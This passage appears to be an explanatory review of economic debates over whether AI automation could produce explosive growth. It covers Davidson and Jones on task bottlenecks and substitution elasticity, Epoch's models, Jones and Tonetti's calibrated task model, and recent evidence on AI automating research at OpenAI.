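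Davidson did not directly answer the collider example. In his report, he lists physical experiments as one of many possible bottlenecks and notes that AI workers could run much faster than human ones, which would speed up the thinking but not the construction of a collider. On travel, his closest reply was that AI researchers could work on whatever people still value, such as a cure for aging. In saying so, he accepted Jones's point that growth would have to come from new inventions rather than more machines.

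### What half the economy is worth

Jones argued mainly from the example of goods that had become abundant and cheap. In 2018, one farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine. Yet farming has shrunk from about half of American output to a couple of percent, because food became so cheap. The amount of computation a dollar buys has grown by more than 30 percent a year for decades, while American productivity growth has if anything slowed. Jones expected AI services to follow the same pattern.

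Davidson thought output could rise a great deal before the price of mental work fell, because top-quality mental work is so scarce today. Jones saw no reason for a delay between the rise in quantity and the fall in price. Jones mentioned a calculation in which AI becomes infinitely productive at half of all tasks and income per person rises by only 50 percent, whereas Davidson calculated a fourfold rise.

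A short formula shows how far apart they were. Suppose the tasks that initially receive a share s of spending become infinitely productive, while the workers and machines on all other tasks stay as they are. With σ below 1, output is multiplied by

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

For half of spending, s is 1/2. Davidson used σ = 2/3, which he described as a standard value, and the formula gives his factor of 4. At σ = 1/2, the value used in the chapter's illustrations, it gives a factor of 2. Jones's gain of 50 percent would require a σ of about 0.37.

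The formula leaves out the workers and machines that the automated tasks no longer need. If they move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a further factor of 1/(1 − s), so in this example every figure doubles. The table also shows how many years of 30 percent growth would produce each gain.

| σ | Gain if freed workers and machines stay idle | Years at 30 percent | Gain if they move to other tasks | Years at 30 percent |
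|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 1.5 times | 1.5 | 3 times | 4.2 |
| 1/2 | 2 times | 2.6 | 4 times | 5.3 |
| 2/3 | 4 times | 5.3 | 8 times | 7.9 |

Jones was right that prices need not lag. With σ at 2/3, a tenfold increase in the output of half the tasks immediately cuts their share of spending from 50 to 24 percent. But total output more than doubles, so Davidson's burst does not depend on a lag in prices.

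Even the largest gain in the table is smaller than the roughly 14-fold increase in output that a decade of 30 percent annual growth would produce. To match that increase if freed workers move to other tasks, AI would have to become infinitely productive at tasks that receive 58 percent of spending when σ is 2/3, or 73 percent when σ is 1/2. The table's gains are upper limits for a fixed list of tasks. New inventions or more machines for the remaining tasks would raise these limits, and the gains from real AI would fall below them because it is not infinitely productive.

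### A forecast built on tasks

Two years later, Davidson put the same σ of 2/3 into a forecasting model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to 100 percent. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model combines Cotra's method of forecasting AI with earlier models of automation such as the chapter's.

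Its central quantity is effective compute, the amount of computation used to train an AI, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. If algorithms become twice as efficient, effective compute doubles. Davidson's best guess was that an AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do 20 percent of them, though he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. He had thin evidence for this, including the improvement from the language model GPT-2 to GPT-3 and the relation between brain size and intelligence.

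Effective compute grows as developers spend more, chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. As it grows, AI takes over more tasks in the production of goods and services, research on chips and research on algorithms. Each of these areas has its own task-based production function, in which the remaining human tasks act as bottlenecks. Automation therefore speeds up the research that leads to further automation.

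Under Davidson's best guesses, the transition takes about 12 years without this feedback and about five with it. In 10,000 simulations with varied inputs, the median transition took about three years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. The median date for full automation of cognitive tasks was 2043. Among the inputs that most affect the speed of the transition, Davidson ranked the compute needed for full automation first and the strength of bottlenecks in research only sixth. Jones's objection therefore matters more for how much output would grow than for how soon AI could do the work.

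Two years before full automation, the median doubling time for world output across the simulations is 2.4 years. That is growth of more than 30 percent a year, so explosive growth starts in the model while people still have cognitive tasks to do. The chapter's equations allow this as a temporary burst. But Davidson warned that his model's growth rates are probably too high because it assumes that firms put AI to work without delay. The model also includes tasks that only physical equipment can do. His "wild guess" was that unlimited AI without additional equipment would raise output about sixfold.

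### Jones on AI in research

In the 2021 review, Jones wrote that machine learning was nowhere near taking over general cognitive functions. His later work starts from much more capable systems. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) said that AI was showing remarkable creativity in some fields, partly because it can avoid the burden of knowledge. He cited GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that proposed about ten times as many stable materials as were previously known. But a promising material is often only the start of a research project, and Jones was more cautious about the tasks that follow.

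Jones had modeled those tasks the year before in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), a paper for the book *The Economics of Transformative AI*. He asked how much faster research would progress on a fixed budget. The answer depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do, how productive it is at them and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back the result. He mostly set the last of these to a value equivalent to σ = 1/2. That matches the median estimate in his study of hundreds of fields with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, though the study measured how researchers' contributions combine, not how machines combine with people.

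Suppose machines of all kinds receive one-third of research spending. If they became infinitely productive at their present tasks, research would go 2.25 times as fast. If only half of those tasks suited AI, and the rest needed equipment such as telescopes, research would go 1.44 times as fast. Automating tasks that researchers now do would speed up research far more. With infinitely productive machines, automating a quarter of those tasks would make research up to 4 times as fast, and automating 90 percent would make it up to 225 times as fast.

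Jones defined transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold, citing Davidson's 2021 report among others for the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. At σ = 1/2, this requires AI to take over about half of human research tasks, however intelligent it is. At Davidson's σ of 2/3, the threshold under the same formula is about 30 percent. Both are well short of full automation, so Jones's model allows a very large acceleration in a field where AI can do most of the work. He suggested pure mathematics and software design as possible cases, and drug development and particle physics as fields where experiments would keep the gains modest.

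A tenfold acceleration in some fields would not make the economy grow ten times as fast. Jones describes a "double bottleneck" in which slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy. The initial speedup would also fade if ideas kept getting harder to find. He therefore gave smaller effects more attention than he had in 2021. If AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent, living standards would reach about 50 times their starting level after 150 years.

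## Epoch's analyses and the rival models of 2026

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, took up Davidson's question and criticized many objections to explosive growth for lacking numbers. Their paper *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) kept the threshold of 30 percent a year but measured growth from the highest previous level of world output, so that recovery from a disaster would not count.

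### Even odds

Their main argument is about the feedback loop between machines and ideas. If AI can replace labor, output depends only on technology and machines:

Y = A K^β

where K includes AI workers and β measures how strongly output rises with K. With φ defined as in the chapter, growth accelerates when

β + λ/(1 − φ) > 1

Bloom and colleagues' estimates put the second term at 0.32, so β needs to be only 0.68. Doubling all machines and AI workers would then need to raise output by only 60 percent, a condition that can hold even if scarce land and other fixed inputs limit output considerably. Trammell and Korinek base their doubts about automating research alone on nearly the same estimate, but in that case there is no β to add to it.

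Another argument holds even without technological progress. It assumes that firms can build AI workers as they build machines. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth then exceeds 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that people invest. They price hardware with the computing power of a human brain at about $15,000. At that price, growth reaches 30 percent if people invest 20 percent of output, a share that Western countries have often saved. The calculation assumes that AI software is as efficient as the brain and that each AI is as productive as an average American worker.

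Their third argument is that automating many tasks within a few years could push growth past 30 percent for a while, even if growth later slowed.

They consider nine objections to these arguments. They take regulation seriously, but think it would have to be global and lasting to prevent explosive growth, and that the falling cost of training AI makes it harder to enforce. They also accept that land, energy and slow-to-build equipment could become bottlenecks, but complain that critics rarely calculate how much growth such limits would still allow. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even" and warn against confidence in that number.

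Both calculations assume an AI that can replace people throughout the economy, but the chapter's bottlenecks matter most before AI reaches that point. Erdil and Besiroglu write that standard models predict explosive growth when AI replaces labor in "a majority or all" tasks. With σ below 1, automating only a majority of tasks produces at most a temporary surge in growth. Their estimate of even odds for explosive growth therefore depends heavily on whether AI will eventually do nearly everything, which economists cannot determine from growth theory.

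### Investment inside the model

In 2025 Epoch published GATE, a model that calculates the pace of automation instead of taking it as an input. In the model, a planner divides output between consumption and investment, including investment in AI. More computing power and better algorithms let AI do more tasks, which raises output and pays for further investment. Software improvements apply immediately to all existing chips, while hardware improvements apply only to new ones. Growth is restrained by the extra cost of investing very quickly, physical limits, and tasks that still require humans.

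In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub called GATE "an impressive achievement" and considered its treatment of hardware and software new and important. His main worry was that the model holds the elasticity of substitution, σ, constant. An AI that now does routine work for an experienced professional may later supervise or replace that professional, and Golub suspected that many of the model's qualitative predictions would change if σ could change too.

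Golub also questioned the planner, because real companies ignore some of the benefits and dangers that their research creates for others, and governments can tax or subsidize them, so actual investment may differ greatly from the planner's choice. He disliked the description of AI as labor that an economy accumulates, because the economy accumulates software and chips, while people switch copies of an AI on and off as needed. He asked for a clearer account of what it costs to run large models, which are usually priced higher per unit of text than small ones. GATE also leaves out new tasks, such as taking part in trials of drugs that AI has designed. This matters in the late stages of automation, when a few new human tasks could become the bottleneck.

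### The task model fitted to American history

Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti have since quantified the bottlenecks in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). In the chapter's basic model, a machine never gets better at a task after taking it over, but Jones and Tonetti let both machines and people improve. A firm replaces a worker when the machine becomes just as cheap, so it gains almost nothing at first. It gains later because the machine keeps improving much faster than the worker would have.

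To measure past automation, they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list tasks that American industries have needed over the past century and estimate when machines took over each one. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. With σ at 0.3, the data imply that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If automation had stopped in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, later productivity growth would have been 87 percent lower.

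Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic", and their results are sensitive to it. If machines took over tasks at half the rate ChatGPT reported, the 3.6 points would shrink to 0.1.

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Part of output pays for research, new ideas improve the machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises output again. They set φ at −2. In the main scenario of their March 2026 draft, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. In January, they had put the gain in output by 2060 at 19 percent. Jones's slides from May gave slightly higher figures than the March draft, with growth reaching 2.6 percent and an income gain of 15 percent.

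The fastest scenario assumes that machines in every industry improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. In the May figures, growth jumps at once to 4.7 percent, then reaches 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040. The March draft had growth of 9.6 percent in 2040 and a singularity, meaning infinite income, shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. The simulation starts in 2020, but American growth did not jump to 4.7 percent then. The dates make more sense if counted from whenever machines in every industry start to improve that fast, which puts the singularity about 40 years later.

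Jones and Tonetti also vary the share of tasks that machines can never do. In the main scenario, the share makes no visible difference for 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines can do every task. If 3 percent of tasks remain human, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year because it then depends on how fast people improve.

They also consider a case between these two, in which the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero without reaching it. In this case, a 1 percent increase in output eventually adds 0.95 percent to output per person through more research and automation. Growth explodes if that number is above 1. Their equation implies that raising φ from −2 to −1.8, with everything else fixed, would push it above 1. But this close to the threshold, growth changes very slowly on either side. At 0.95, growth still approaches 19 percent a year, but it takes a very long time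 to get there.

### Why free software adds so little

Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2 percent if σ were 1/2. Software receives about 2 percent of GDP, and at that value of σ, a task's share of spending in the model works like a step's share of the time a worker spends on a job. If a step that takes 2 percent of the time becomes instantaneous, the worker finishes about 2 percent more jobs. At σ = 0.3, the gain in GDP is less than 1 percent.

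The formula that Davidson and Benjamin Jones had argued over also applies to all cognitive work. Jones and Tonetti assume that such work accounts for half of labor's work, or a third of GDP. Making it infinitely productive raises output by about 19 percent at σ = 0.3, assuming the cognitive workers are left idle. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled the labor there, output would rise by about 48 percent under the same equations.

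A more basic limitation is that the 2 percent covers only tasks that software already does. Cheaper software may also take over tasks that people do now, and by Jones and Tonetti's own accounting, most past growth came from moving tasks to machines. The calculation is a good argument against expecting cheap code alone to transform the economy, but it doesn't limit how much AI could add by doing jobs other than writing software.

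The *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published Jones's essay on these ideas in summer 2026. Its managing editor agreed in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) that the effect on growth would probably be modest for that long. Jones nevertheless expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. In the essay, he adds that weak links may bring the dangers of AI sooner than the benefits. AI has to improve nearly every link to raise growth a great deal, but a criminal with an AI that excels at software engineering needs to break only one, such as the financial system.

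### Objections to the slow path

Dominic Coey criticized the January draft in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). In Jones and Tonetti's model, each new idea improves machines at every task in the same proportion. Coey expects companies to direct their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. This is a strong objection, because the model implies that scarce tasks command high prices. But directing research at a bottleneck would not help if no amount of research could automate the task.

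Coey also pointed out that the model has only one stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI research speeding up AI research in particular. He doubted that φ and λ would keep their historical values, since AI may help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. The main scenario is so close to the threshold that a modest rise in φ could change its long-run outcome.

He also suggests adding digital workers, which firms could multiply by investing in AI. That would change less than it seems to, because machines in the model already replace people completely at any task where they are cheaper. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they were good at the tasks that the model automates last.

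Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts general-purpose robots by about 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. By 2026 Jones was using a σ of 0.2, but the blogger argues that σ between human and automated tasks stops mattering once no essential task needs a human. Growth would then be limited by things like energy. This follows from the model if the robots arrive on time. The case for 2030 is much less secure, because it extrapolates from AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks to physical ones.

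### A network of research sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Korinek, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, models the feedback that Coey found missing. It divides research into sectors that make one another more productive. For example, better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips can help researchers write better software. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

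Links between software and chips can produce an explosion that neither sector could produce alone, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software leads, through software research alone, to a further improvement of 0.8 percent. Each round is smaller than the last, and progress slows. Now suppose that the same 1 percent also improves chips by 0.5 percent, and that every 1 percent improvement in chips improves software by 0.5 percent. The better chips then add 0.25 percent to software, for a total of 1.05 percent, so each round is larger than the one before.

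Davidson and colleagues fit a simulation to trends in AI progress. When machines do all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the simulation produces a singularity within six years. They find that with σ below 1, bottlenecks do not prevent the singularity if automation advances fast enough. As in the chapter, the effect of a single step to 5 percent would gradually fade, so machines have to keep taking over the remaining tasks quickly.

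### Forty years or six

The six years begin when machines already do all software research, while Jones and Tonetti's 40 years include the time machines need to take over the tasks. Part of the gap between the papers therefore comes from their different starting points, and someone who expected full automation of software research to take decades could accept both.

The papers also differ on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti's φ of −2 describes the whole economy, while Davidson and colleagues draw on evidence from AI, where progress has been much faster. In a model that links research sectors, fast progress in one sector can raise productivity in the others. A model with a single stock of ideas averages that progress with slower progress elsewhere.

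The right σ for AI research is very uncertain. One attempt to estimate it examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between researchers and computing from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If the two were complements, the labs should have spent a growing share of their budgets on people, but they didn't. The resulting estimate of σ is about 2.6, which makes computing a very good substitute for researchers.

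The opposite result appears if researchers need experiments nearly as large as the newest models. Those experiments became more expensive as models grew, yet labs spent a larger share of their budgets on them, as one would expect if nothing could replace them. This version gives a σ of −0.1, which is impossible in theory but within the margin of error of zero. If σ is about zero and the supply of chips is fixed, automated researchers cannot cause an explosion unless φ is above 1, meaning that each percent of progress is easier than the last.

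The researchers who made the estimates lean slightly toward the version with large experiments. They had to guess much of the data, including how much computing labs used for research, which they inferred from one year of OpenAI's spending. Davidson and colleagues' model also offers a way around the bottleneck, since higher output can pay for more chips, but six years leaves little time to build the factories.

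Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that expert forecasts differed mainly because experts disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. The speed of automation still matters a great deal in the two growth models, and there is now some direct evidence about it from inside an AI company.

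OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimated that the company's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks handed to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks checking on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

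Between March and October, the share of these tasks that the agents failed to complete fell by 30 percent, from 77 to 54 percent. In Jones and Tonetti's March simulations, the share of tasks that people still do initially falls by 1.7 percent a year in the main scenario and 4 percent a year in the fastest one. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI counted tasks of one length that its staff chose to give to agents, and a person still has to check work that fails about half the time. But it suggests that automation in AI research is moving much faster than the historical rates in the model. The failures in complex coding are the kind of bottleneck that Jones and Tonetti expect to slow it down.
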